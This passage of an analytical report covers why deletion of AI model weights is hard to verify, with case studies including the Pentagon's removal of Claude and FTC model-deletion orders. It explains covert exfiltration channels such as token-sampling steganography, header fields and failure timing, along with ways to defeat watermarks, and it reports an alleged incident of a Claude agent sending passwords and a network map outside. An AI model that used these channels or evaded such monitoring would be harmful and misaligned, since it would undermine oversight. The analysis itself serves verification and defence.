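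15 minutes × 100,000 = 1.5 million minutes, or nearly three years.

Training only an adapter would not help as much as its size suggests, because every step still runs the data through the whole model.

Weng and colleagues use protected hardware instead of these proofs. Their system runs SISA inside an Intel SGX enclave, an area of memory that the rest of the computer can't read or alter, and uses attestation to show what ran there. This avoids most of the cryptographic work. But the enclaves they describe gave applications only about 94 MB of memory, or 188 MB in a newer version, so the system has to keep most data and models outside the enclave and check them as it loads them. The 4 GB adapter alone is more than 20 times the larger limit.

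Later Intel server processors allow much bigger enclaves, and accelerators with a confidential mode might be able to attest to a whole fine-tuning run. This seems the more realistic way to check work on a large model. But TEE.fail showed that attestation reports can be forged, and an agency that could forge them could report a training run that never happened.

### What the proofs leave out

A proof that the agency ran an approximate unlearning program correctly doesn't show that the program works. If the method leaves secrets that reappear when the model is compressed, the agency can prove that it ran every step correctly and still release them. The ally would have to insist on retraining, or on another method with its own guarantee of erasure.

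Both systems also track records, but a secret can move from one record to another. Eisenhofer and colleagues do not cover the case of an owner who adds deleted data again under a new identity. They suggest that a public log of additions could help detect this, but an honest user might have similar data. If an analyst summarised the ally's report and added the summary to the training set, the summary would be a new record with a different hash. The agency could then truthfully prove that the original report was absent, even if the summary remained.

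If the agency began with a commercial model, the proof covers only the training that the agency did itself. The ally would have to accept the developer's word about the earlier training, or assume that its own secret reports were never on the public internet.

Finally, the agency may keep the old model. Weng and colleagues warn that a dishonest company could remove the data from one copy of a model and keep using another to answer customers. Their system therefore requires proof that later answers come from the new model, and an extra auditor monitors the service. That works for a service the ally can query, but not for a checkpoint on the agency's secret network, which can keep answering the agency's own analysts with the ally's reports still in its weights.

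## Why can nobody prove that every copy is gone?

Once someone has had unsupervised access to a model's weights, no later test of their hardware can prove that they kept no copy. Copying takes seconds, leaves the original unchanged, and can put the weights on an undeclared drive. A distrustful developer can only make a hidden copy harder to get out of the building, riskier to keep, and less useful to run. Some tools for this are in everyday use, but many exist only as designs.

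### Two hospital groups with identical test results

Two hypothetical hospital groups have each run a developer's model for three years and have now wiped every server. One group kept no copy, but at the other, an administrator copied the 500 GB quantised model onto a portable drive in the second year and locked the drive in a safe.

To copy a file, a computer only has to read it. Reading doesn't change the bits, so the file's hash is the same before and after. The server may have logged the read, but an administrator can edit the log or take the weights from a backup instead. The administrator can then store the copy on anything that holds data, and could encrypt it to look like random noise or split it across a hundred phones at 5 GB each.

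Any test of erasure covers only the memory that a group presents for it. Suppose two groups erase the drives they present, but one keeps a copy on another drive in a safe. When the developer reads back the presented drives, it finds only zeros. Both groups pass a proof of secure erasure, and a laboratory that dismantles the drives finds nothing. Every test gives the same result whether or not there is a drive in the safe, so no combination of them can show the developer which group is honest.

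In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study of how states could check each other's compliance with AI treaties, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to show credibly that nobody has copied a set of data. They also note that a state can show that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but may need a great deal of evidence to show that it lacks one. Some negatives are easy to prove because an inspector can look everywhere that matters, as when checking that a drawer is empty.

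The developer cannot list every place where a copy might be. If it had controlled every server, cable and doorway since the weights arrived, it would have a finite list to check and could make a strong case that no copy exists. Monitoring that begins when the licence ends misses any copying during the previous three years.

### Why plutonium is easier to account for

Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium. For each plant and period, they calculate

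opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for.

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg, ships 30 kg and has 82 kg at the end, 8 kg is missing. That is roughly the amount the International Atomic Energy Agency assumes a state needs for one bomb. Measurements are never exact, but taking plutonium from the plant always leaves less of it there.

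The same calculation can't detect an extra copy of model weights. The hospital group received one copy, shipped none and counted one at the end, so the balance is zero whether or not there is a second copy in the safe.

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when a state may have a secret plant, because material made there never enters the accounts. But a secret copy of a model is harder to find, because it needs only a drive, while a secret plant needs buildings, equipment, uranium and staff, any of which might reveal it.

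### How long it takes to copy a model

The time needed to send a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. The weights of the trillion-parameter model take up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, so a link of 400 gigabits a second can send them in 40 seconds. A connection of 10 megabits a second (Mb/s) needs about 18.5 days.

| File | At 400 Gb/s | At 10 Mb/s | At 1 kb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
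| Full checkpoint, 14 TB | 4 min 40 s | 130 days | 3,500 years |
| 16-bit weights, 2 TB | 40 s | 18.5 days | 500 years |
| Quantised weights, 500 GB | 10 s | 4.6 days | 127 years |
| Adapter, 4 GB | 0.08 s | 53 min | 1 year |
| Smaller adapter, 1 GB | 0.02 s | 13 min | 93 days |
| Encryption key, 32 bytes | Instant | Instant | 0.26 s |

Given these figures, some operators might limit how fast a cluster can send data out. The limit need not affect users much, because text takes little bandwidth. At about 4 bytes per token, 10 Mb/s carries some 310,000 tokens a second. If each accelerator produces 2,000 tokens a second, that is enough for about 150 accelerators.

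Large clusters need faster connections, which weakens the limit. At the same rates, 200,000 accelerators would produce 12.8 gigabits of text a second. A thief using all of a connection that fast could send the 2 TB of weights in 21 minutes, or in about 35 hours using only 1% of it to avoid attention.

A network limit also does little to protect small files. Suppose the hospital's connection runs at 10 Mb/s and a thief again uses only 1% of it. Sending the full weights would take five years, longer than the three-year licence, but sending the 4 GB adapter would take less than four days. If an encrypted copy were already outside, sending its 32-byte key would take a few milliseconds. A network limit also can't stop someone from carrying a copy out on a drive.

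### Quantum proof of deletion

A recipient can prove deletion for one kind of data, an encrypted message stored partly in quantum states. The laws of physics prevent anyone from copying these states perfectly. In 2020 the cryptographers Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam published a scheme for certified deletion, in which the recipient proves that it can no longer recover the message.

A photon, or particle of light, can carry one bit in its polarisation. The sender can write the bit in an upright basis, where vertical means 0 and horizontal means 1, or in a diagonal basis, where the two slanting directions mean 0 and 1. Measuring the photon in the basis the sender didn't use gives a random result and destroys the bit.

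Here is a toy version with six photons that protects a one-bit message:

| Photon | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis, which the sender keeps secret | Upright | Diagonal | Upright | Diagonal | Diagonal | Upright |
| Bit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Result if the recipient measures diagonally | Random | 0 | Random | 1 | 0 | Random |

1. The sender adds up the upright bits, 1 + 0 + 0. The total is odd, so the sender flips the message bit before sending it. An even total would have left it unchanged.
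2. To read the message, the recipient needs the secret list of bases. It then measures photons 1, 3 and 6 in the upright basis and works out whether to flip the bit back.
3. To delete the message, the recipient measures all six photons diagonally and returns the results as its certificate.
4. The sender checks the results for photons 2, 4 and 5. If they are 0, 1 and 0, the sender accepts the certificate.

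The measurement that produces the certificate destroys the upright bits, and with them the message. To cheat, a recipient would have to measure the upright photons in the upright basis, but it doesn't know which photons those are. If it measured all six that way, it would have to guess the three diagonal results and would pass with probability 1/8. With 100 diagonal photons, the chance would be 1 in 2^100, about 10^−30.

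Broadbent and Islam analysed a fuller scheme that also tolerates some errors, and proved that cleverer measurements give a cheating recipient no meaningful advantage. Even if the sender published the list of bases after receiving a valid certificate, the recipient could not recover the message. Hiroka, Morimae and colleagues (2021) later extended the idea to public-key encryption, and Bartusek and Khurana (2023) gave a general method that works for many kinds of encryption.

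None of this helps with the hospital's weights, because the guarantee holds only if the recipient didn't have the list of bases when it made the certificate. A recipient with the list can measure each photon in its proper basis and get both the message and a valid certificate. The hospital group had to decrypt the weights to run the model, and after that it had ordinary bits it could copy.

Certified deletion could work for an encrypted model that nobody has decrypted. Suppose a developer leaves such a model with an agency for use in an emergency and later wants it back. The developer could store the 2 TB as ordinary encrypted data and encode only the 256-bit key in the quantum states of photons. The agency could then prove that it had given up its chance to read the key. But it would have to keep those fragile states intact for as long as it held the model, perhaps months, which seems well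 beyond today's quantum memories.

A more ambitious idea is to lease out a program as a quantum state that the customer can run but not copy. Ananth and La Placa showed in 2021 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no method can do this for every program. Such leasing would also need a quantum computer, whereas today's models run on ordinary chips.

### Recording everything that leaves

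A company can record the traffic that leaves its network with equipment already on sale. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of the stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, which used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy, timestamp and capture its network traffic. But in the hospital's case, the group would own the recorder and could delete any recordings it wanted to hide.

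Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a network tap for treaties between rival states, which would distrust each other's chips. It sits where a data centre's network meets the outside world and works like this:

1. The tap computes a hash for each group of packets entering or leaving and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
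2. A passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fibre, gives the owner a copy of everything the verifier receives. The owner can therefore check that the tap isn't leaking its data.
3. The owner stores the original traffic.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The owner has to send the matching traffic to a secure facility, which checks it against the hashes and tests whether the declared computations would have produced it.

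The owner can't substitute harmless data, because its hash would not match. Suppose 2 TB of a month's 100 TB of outgoing traffic, or 2%, was stolen weights. If the facility can recognise stolen data, 150 random checks have a 95% chance of finding some. For the 4 GB adapter, the same chance requires about 75,000 checks.

A careful thief would hide the weights inside legitimate traffic. Packets have header fields that software can fill freely, and the gaps between packets can also carry a message. In the proposed design, a component called an active warden overwrites the free fields with random numbers that both sides helped generate, and releases the packets on a fixed schedule.

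The model's answers are harder to clean. A model chooses among likely tokens partly at random, so its owner could steer those choices to spell out hidden data. The secure facility can rerun the model with the same random numbers, but rounding can differ slightly between runs, so the check has to allow small deviations. Cankaya and colleagues put the remaining room at about 0.1 bits per token. For a cluster of 200,000 accelerators, that comes to

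200,000 × 2,000 tokens a second × 0.1 bits = 40 Mb/s.

At that speed, a 1 TB model would leak in under three days and the 4 GB adapter in 13 minutes. This worst case assumes that every accelerator is busy and the owner controls every answer. Exact reruns would prevent most of this leakage, and the paper cites recent evidence that they are possible without slowing the work much. The owner could also fake hardware failures and use their timing as a code. This would carry only about 1,250 bits a day, but that is enough to send an encryption key in five hours.

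So far, Cankaya and colleagues have a design and a Python simulation that ran at about 39 Mb/s, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre runs at 100 Gb/s. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Researchers at Rice University have built an active warden from a programmable network switch. According to *A system overview*, nobody has yet built one with its logic hardwired into a chip, which a treaty would probably need.

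The tap also has to be on the only route out of the data centre. The owner might get signals past it by radio, through the power lines or as sound. The working paper argues that holding such channels below a few kilobits a second is much more achievable than eliminating them. That limit would protect a full model, which would take 500 years to leak at 1 kb/s, but someone could still send the 1 GB adapter in about three months.

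Harack and colleagues suggest another barrier, a gateway that encrypts all outgoing data with two keys, one from each side. Anyone who copied the output could read it only if both sides agreed. This would suit transfers between two monitored sites, but a public service has to send its customers answers they can read.

### Registers, drives, inspectors and staff

A copy register lists every known copy of a model, with each copy's hash, location and keeper. It needs no new technology, and it follows RAND's advice to keep a central inventory. An inspector can check that each copy is at its listed location, but can't check that the list is complete. The register still helps, because any unlisted copy that turned up, even a forgotten version on an engineer's workstation, would count as a breach that staff would have to explain.

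Storage accounting applies the nuclear inspectors' method to drives. If a site has bought 1,000 drives of 16 TB and an inspector finds 997, the missing three could hold 24 copies of the 2 TB weights. The method works only if the site controls which drives come in, since anyone can buy a drive in a shop. Timed memory challenges, like those in a proof of secure erasure, could also help. But according to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, nobody seems to have shown that the timing can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

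Site inspections have a longer history. Harack and colleagues propose a system modeled on nuclear arms control, in which inspectors compare the equipment to the declared design, monitor the entrances, and return at random or when something looks suspicious. They should be able to find a server hidden behind a wall, but a drive in someone's pocket is much harder to find.

Owners may refuse inspections for reasons other than hiding a copy. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared that what they learned about his security forces would help his enemies attack him. A hospital group that refuses to let a developer's staff search its offices may be protecting its patients' records.

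People may notice things that equipment misses. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of verification for large-scale AI. The three technical layers are security features in AI chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and staff interviews. They think these three could offer some assurance with relatively little preparation, but that it will probably remain possible to evade the technical layers until much more research has been done.

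Whistleblowers help more when more people know the secret. If each person who knew had an independent 5% chance of reporting it, a secret shared by 50 people would have a 92% chance of coming out, compared with about 10% for a secret shared by two. Training a frontier model in secret would take a large team, but a single administrator can copy the weights.

### Recognising a copy that surfaces

A developer can also mark its weights so that it can recognise a stolen copy later. One kind of watermark works by shifting many weights very slightly in a secret pattern of ups and downs. Suppose the developer picks 1 million weights and shifts each by 1% of the weights' typical spread. One shifted weight reveals nothing, but across all of them the pattern stands out from chance by

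0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10 standard deviations.

If a thief then added random noise as large as the weights' spread, which would probably ruin the model, the signal would still be about 7 standard deviations. The developer could give every customer a different pattern and use it to trace a copy found online to whoever leaked it.

A fingerprint does a similar job without changing the weights. The developer records features that the model already has, such as unusual answers to certain prompts, and looks for them in a suspect model. Unlike a hash, a good fingerprint can survive quantisation or light fine-tuning.

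A determined thief can defeat both. For example, reordering a network's internal units leaves its behaviour unchanged but moves the marked weights, so the developer has to work out the new order before it can look for the pattern. Training a new model to imitate the stolen one produces new weights without the pattern. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says people can get around these techniques with some effort, but compares them to fingerprints in forensics, which are useful even though criminals can wear gloves.

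Marks help only after a copy surfaces. The developer can't check for them on a drive that stays in a safe or in a model on another state's secret network. Identifying a leaked copy also doesn't bring it back, although the Institute notes that stopping further downloads can slow the spread.

### Does a hidden copy matter if nobody can run it?

The main reason for hope about hidden copies is that a stored model does nothing until someone runs it. To run a frontier model at scale, a thief needs AI chips, which are expensive, come from a small number of factories and use a lot of power. At about 700 watts each, 200,000 H100s draw 140 megawatts. If inspectors could account for all the large clusters and what they were running, a thief would have few places to run a stolen model at that scale.

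Harack and colleagues make a related case for regulating chips instead of data. The world has a finite number of chips, so the more of them inspectors can account for, the fewer remain for secret work. They think that with serious effort, states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years.

This would be a strong safeguard against a rival who wanted to sell a stolen model to millions of customers or use a large cluster to train it further. It is much weaker against someone who wants to use the model quietly. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, but the 500 GB quantised model fits on one server with eight chips. Even if each chip ran at a tenth of the 2,000 tokens a second assumed above, that server would produce about 138 million tokens a day, roughly the length of a thousand long novels, which would be plenty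 for an intelligence agency or a team of hackers.

Small models hardly need special hardware. A model with 8 billion parameters takes 4 GB at 4 bits per weight and runs on a good laptop. An adapter for a public model is just as easy to use, since anyone can download the public model. Small models can also run in vehicles and weapons, where Harack and colleagues expect detailed verification to face severe political obstacles.

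The amount of hardware needed to run a given model also tends to fall. If the number of chips halved every year, a model that needs eight today would need only one after three years. The owner of a hidden copy could therefore wait until it runs on too few chips to be monitored. Inspectors could lower the threshold for monitoring, but over time they would have to include ordinary office computers.

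Information in a model's weights can stay sensitive long after a general-purpose model has lost much of its value. By the time a stolen frontier model can run on a laptop, anyone may be able to download a better one, and its developer may no longer care about it. But US rules allow many secrets to stay classified for 25 years, and some for longer. If the hidden copy is an adapter that has memorised the location of a secret radar station, anyone who can run it on a laptop could reveal the location with a single prompt.

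## What happened when removal or deletion was ordered?

In the best-documented cases, the organisation that held the model or the data also vouched for its removal. Regulators sometimes demanded a sworn statement, which can lead to prosecution if it is false, but there seems to be no public record of an outsider checking the storage afterwards. The Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's Claude models in 2026 ended with an announcement that use had stopped, but the department has not said whether anyone erased the weights.

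### The Pentagon's order to remove Claude

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since November 2024 through the software company Palantir, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Preliminary Injunction Ruling* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, on Anthropic's partners' platforms. The Pentagon later pressed Anthropic to allow Claude to be used for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave his department six months to stop using the company's products.

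The detailed instructions came in a 6 March memo from Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that she gave commanders 180 days to remove the products from their systems, including those for nuclear weapons and missile defence. Contractors had the same time to stop using them on defence work. Only Davies could grant an exemption, and only for "mission-critical activities" with no viable alternative. Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon* adds that contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, who then had to certify that they had complied.

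On 2 April, Davies issued a memo nearly identical to the first, which restarted the 180-day count and moved the deadline from 2 September to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The new memo left out the description of Anthropic as an unacceptable supply-chain risk. Lin had blocked one of the two legal designations behind the ban a week earlier, which may explain the omission.

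The Air Force then issued its order on 21 May, and its research laboratory wrote to contractors seven weeks later, on 9 July. The laboratory asked them to report by 1 August any use of Anthropic's products and to remove the products by 1 September, which left it four weeks for paperwork before the department's deadline.

Many users didn't want to give Claude up. In March, Reuters reported in Military Times that some staff were deliberately slow to replace it, and that developers stood to lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data. Some officials and contractors were considering how to remove Claude so that they could restore it quickly if the dispute ended. That would be a practical reason to keep a copy of the weights, though no one Reuters interviewed described doing so.

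### What contractors had to sign

A contractor might use Claude without knowing it, because software companies build on one another's products. A firm that buys a program for summarising documents may not know which model writes the summaries. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer quoted by Financial Express, said most vendors would find it very hard to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their whole supply chain. They might not even be able to rule out open-source code from the company.

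The forms also varied in what they asked. Mayer Brown's *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026), a law firm's advice to contractors, says some asked only whether a company "does" or "does not" use Anthropic's products on a contract. One was so badly worded that a contractor could arguably have ticked either box. Other forms asked about suppliers' use, products with Claude built in and any plans to adopt Claude later.

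Large contractors wrote their own versions for their suppliers. Some let suppliers either certify that a full audit had found no Anthropic products or attach a plan to remove them by a fixed date. General Atomics' *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026) told suppliers only to read the memo, take appropriate measures and expect that they might be asked to confirm compliance.

Many of the questionnaires warned signatories that knowingly lying to the federal government is a crime under the False Statements Act. The warning gives a company a strong reason to investigate before it signs, but it doesn't help much if the company investigates and misunderstands the software, because an honest mistake is not a crime under the Act.

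Mayer Brown advised contractors to state which systems they had checked and to certify only what they had verified. This is sensible advice for contractors, and it would also help the Pentagon see which systems nobody had examined. But the forms covered the use of Anthropic's products, and most contractors would have used Claude over the internet without ever holding its weights. For them, removal meant closing accounts and changing software.

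### From 90% to "ceased"

On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that the move away from Anthropic on classified systems was about 90% complete. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the work on Maven had moved "months ago". Maven is the Palantir-run platform the military uses to organise intelligence and identify possible targets. Michael did not say whether the 90% referred to systems, users or tasks, so the remaining 10% could have been a few minor programs or a single program that analysts used all day.

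Two courts had meanwhile reached opposite conclusions about the ban. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. She noted in her *Summary Judgment Order* (2026) that officials had kept negotiating with the company and were discussing its newer Mythos model, which she thought inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), so the Pentagon could continue to exclude Claude from its own systems and from defence contract work.

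On Monday 5 October the department told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", and it gave the same statement to MeriTalk, a trade publication. The BBC's report, republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, cites several people who said the department was still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. The deadline fell that week, so the department could have met it or missed it by a few days.

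The BBC's sources also said that Claude was part of Maven, which appears to contradict Michael, but the BBC does not give a separate date for that use. Palantir could have moved Maven to other models in the summer while analysts continued to use Claude elsewhere. The Marine Corps had decided by 20 March, when a colonel told Janes that it would not use Claude in Maven.

There are also reasons to doubt that the move was quick. Reuters reported in March that Palantir had made many of Maven's prompts and workflows with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it would have to rebuild parts of the system. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Swapping the model inside an approved system might be faster, and the Pentagon could have granted itself exceptions. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown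 University, told the BBC that the time it took showed that such models "are not just plug and play". Records of which model answered Maven's requests would show when the change happened, but neither Palantir nor the Pentagon seems to have published any.

Later statements made it less clear whether the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. On 20 November a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using it at all. "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities," he replied, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That is narrower than the October statement and would allow other uses, such as finding flaws in software, though he may have been speaking loosely.

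A removal order also can't stop people from bringing in their own tools. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* summarises a WIRED investigation published on 29 October. An Accenture contractor allegedly connected a personal Claude account to an unclassified Pentagon network for about two months, and the agent appeared to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture said an independent investigation had found the allegations without merit. If they are true, the contractor used a model running elsewhere, so erasing every copy of the weights on Pentagon systems would not have prevented the incident.

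The legal dispute is also unfinished. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. If Anthropic wins, the department may have to undo parts of the removal.

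### Ceasing use and erasing weights

An engineer could end the Pentagon's use of Claude in Maven by changing one setting so that queries go to a different model. Claude's weights may still be on the same servers, with further copies in backups and snapshots, and someone could later restore the old setting.

Scientific American reported that Claude sat on top of existing software in a few tightly controlled parts of the classified environment, and that staff had to disconnect each integration separately. Disconnecting them all would satisfy an order to stop using the product, but to erase the weights, someone would also have to find the storage behind each integration, which may have belonged to a cloud provider or Palantir.

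No public document seems to describe anyone sanitising a drive or server that held Claude's weights, or checking that the sanitisation had worked. The published accounts of the memos mention removal, exemptions, risk plans and certification, but not wiping. The drives may still have been sanitised. Certificates of sanitisation for classified systems would rarely be public, and the ordinary rules for classified drives would apply whether or not the memos repeated them. Alternatively, staff could have kept the drives in use on the same secret network, with the weights still on them.

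The Pentagon may not have cared much about leftover files. It argued that Anthropic could manipulate a model the military depended on, and an unused model can't fail during an operation. Anthropic has more reason to worry about an idle copy because its weights are a trade secret, but it has little ability to check whether one remains. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government gave up its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after deployment. A company that can't access a deployed model to change it presumably can't delete it or confirm that someone else has.

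### The FTC's orders to delete models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has ordered companies to destroy models, reasoning that a company should not keep the benefit of data it obtained improperly.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about facial recognition, kept photos after people deactivated their accounts, and used faces from users' pictures to develop technology that it sold to other businesses. The final order of May 2021 gave Everalbum 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. It gave the company 90 days to delete the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without consent, and any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users. For each deletion, Everalbum had to send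 the FTC a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

Because the order covered models trained even "in part" on users' photographs, Everalbum would have had to delete an entire model trained on a million public photographs and a thousand from its users. The order therefore didn't depend on machine unlearning, and nobody had to argue about how much the users' photographs had affected the weights. It also covered later versions of a model, including any since fine-tuned on clean data.

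In 2022 the FTC used similar wording against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which offered a weight-loss app to children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that they had collected children's data without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. The companies agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the improperly collected data and destroy any models or algorithms built with it.

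Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that the system often accused innocent customers. The December 2023 settlement banned Rite Aid from using the technology for surveillance for five years. It also gave the company 45 days to delete the photos and videos involved, along with any data, models or algorithms derived from them. Where Rite Aid could identify third parties that had received this material, it had to tell them to delete it and ask for written confirmation.

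The FTC has applied the approach to other kinds of data. In 2023 it required Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, to delete models and algorithms derived from customers' videos that its staff had reviewed unlawfully. In 2024 it required Avast, an antivirus company, to delete browsing data it had passed to a subsidiary for sale, along with any products or algorithms derived from that data.

None of these orders seems to have required an independent examiner to check the company's storage for the models it was told to delete. Rite Aid had to pay for outside assessments, but those covered its information security programme. The FTC can usually demand records and interview employees for years after an order, and a company that violates the order risks heavy fines. These powers are useful if investigators already have a reason to be suspicious, but an old model on a forgotten backup disk would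 probably not give them one.

### Destroying books but keeping models

The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* requires Anthropic to delete data but lets it keep its models, which is almost the reverse of the FTC's approach. Authors had sued Anthropic for copying their books to train Claude. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was lawful, but that Anthropic could not justify downloading millions of pirated copies for a permanent library. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works.

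Anthropic also agreed to destroy the original files it had downloaded from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, along with any copies made from them. It must do so within 30 days after final judgment, unless another legal duty requires it to keep the files. The settlement does not require Anthropic to delete or retrain any model.

Claude may therefore still be able to recite some of the books, but authors kept the right to sue over infringing output.

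An inspector with access to Anthropic's storage would have an advantage that the FTC lacked, because the pirated collections circulated as torrents, which come with hashes of their contents. A program could use those hashes to recognise an unaltered file without anyone reading it. The inspector would have to search for passages to find plain text that an engineer had extracted for training. The publicly described terms do not give the authors a right to make such a search.

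### When a court forbids deletion

On 13 May 2025, in the copyright lawsuits that The New York Times and others brought against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to remove. OpenAI normally erased a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days of a user deleting it. The publishers had argued that ChatGPT might have reproduced their articles in some of these deleted conversations.

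For the next few months, when a user deleted a conversation, it disappeared from the screen but OpenAI kept the text. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its promises to users and possibly with privacy laws. European law gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions for legal claims, but it is debatable whether those exceptions cover a blanket order from an American court. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise customers or customers who had an agreement that OpenAI would store nothing.

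OpenAI said it kept the preserved data in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open. Restricting access this way reduces the privacy risk but doesn't replace deletion. The general duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI still had to keep much of the data it had already set aside.

The same conflict could arise whenever a removal ends up in court. The D.C. Circuit cited occasions on which Claude had supposedly refused the government's requests. Logs of those refusals could be evidence, which parties to a lawsuit generally have to preserve, so the Pentagon might have had to keep the logs even if it was free to erase the weights. The exception in the Bartz settlement matters for the same reason, because music publishers were also suing Anthropic over its training data, and a court could require the company to keep files that the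 authors want destroyed.

An owner in this position could move the disputed files to separate encrypted storage, give the key to a court-approved third party, and erase everything else. When the duty to preserve ends, the third party would destroy the key. Until then, it would be more truthful for the owner to certify which files it kept, and under which order, than to certify that it erased everything.

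### How the cases compare

| Case | What had to go | Who vouched for it | Evidence required | Could an outsider detect a retained copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon and Claude | Anthropic's products on defence systems and defence contract work | The department for itself, and contractors for their own systems | Forms, questionnaires and removal plans, with no public requirement to prove a wipe | Continued use might show up in logs or reach journalists, but idle weights would not |
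| FTC orders | Improperly obtained data and models built with it | The company | A sworn statement in Everalbum's case, with later access to records | Only if the company used or shared it, or an employee reported it |
| Bartz settlement | Pirated books and copies of them, but no models | Anthropic | No publicly described inspection | Unaltered files would be easy to recognise, but only with access to the storage |
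| OpenAI preservation order | Nothing, because the court suspended deletion | OpenAI, for keeping the data | Preserved logs that the court could order it to produce | Missing logs might leave a visible gap |

OpenAI's position was the easiest to check because it could show the court the logs it had kept, while the other organisations had to convince someone that files no longer existed. The FTC's sworn statements are stronger evidence than the Pentagon's announcement because the person who signs can go to prison for lying. Even so, a sworn statement is only reliable if the signer knows where all the copies are.

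In 2015 Facebook learned that a researcher had passed data on millions of its users to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. It demanded that everyone involved delete the data, and they certified that they had. In March 2018 The New York Times and The Observer, with help from former Cambridge Analytica employee Christopher Wylie, reported that copies still existed. A Times reporter had seen some of the raw data. In 2019 the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, which had already gone out of business, to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it.
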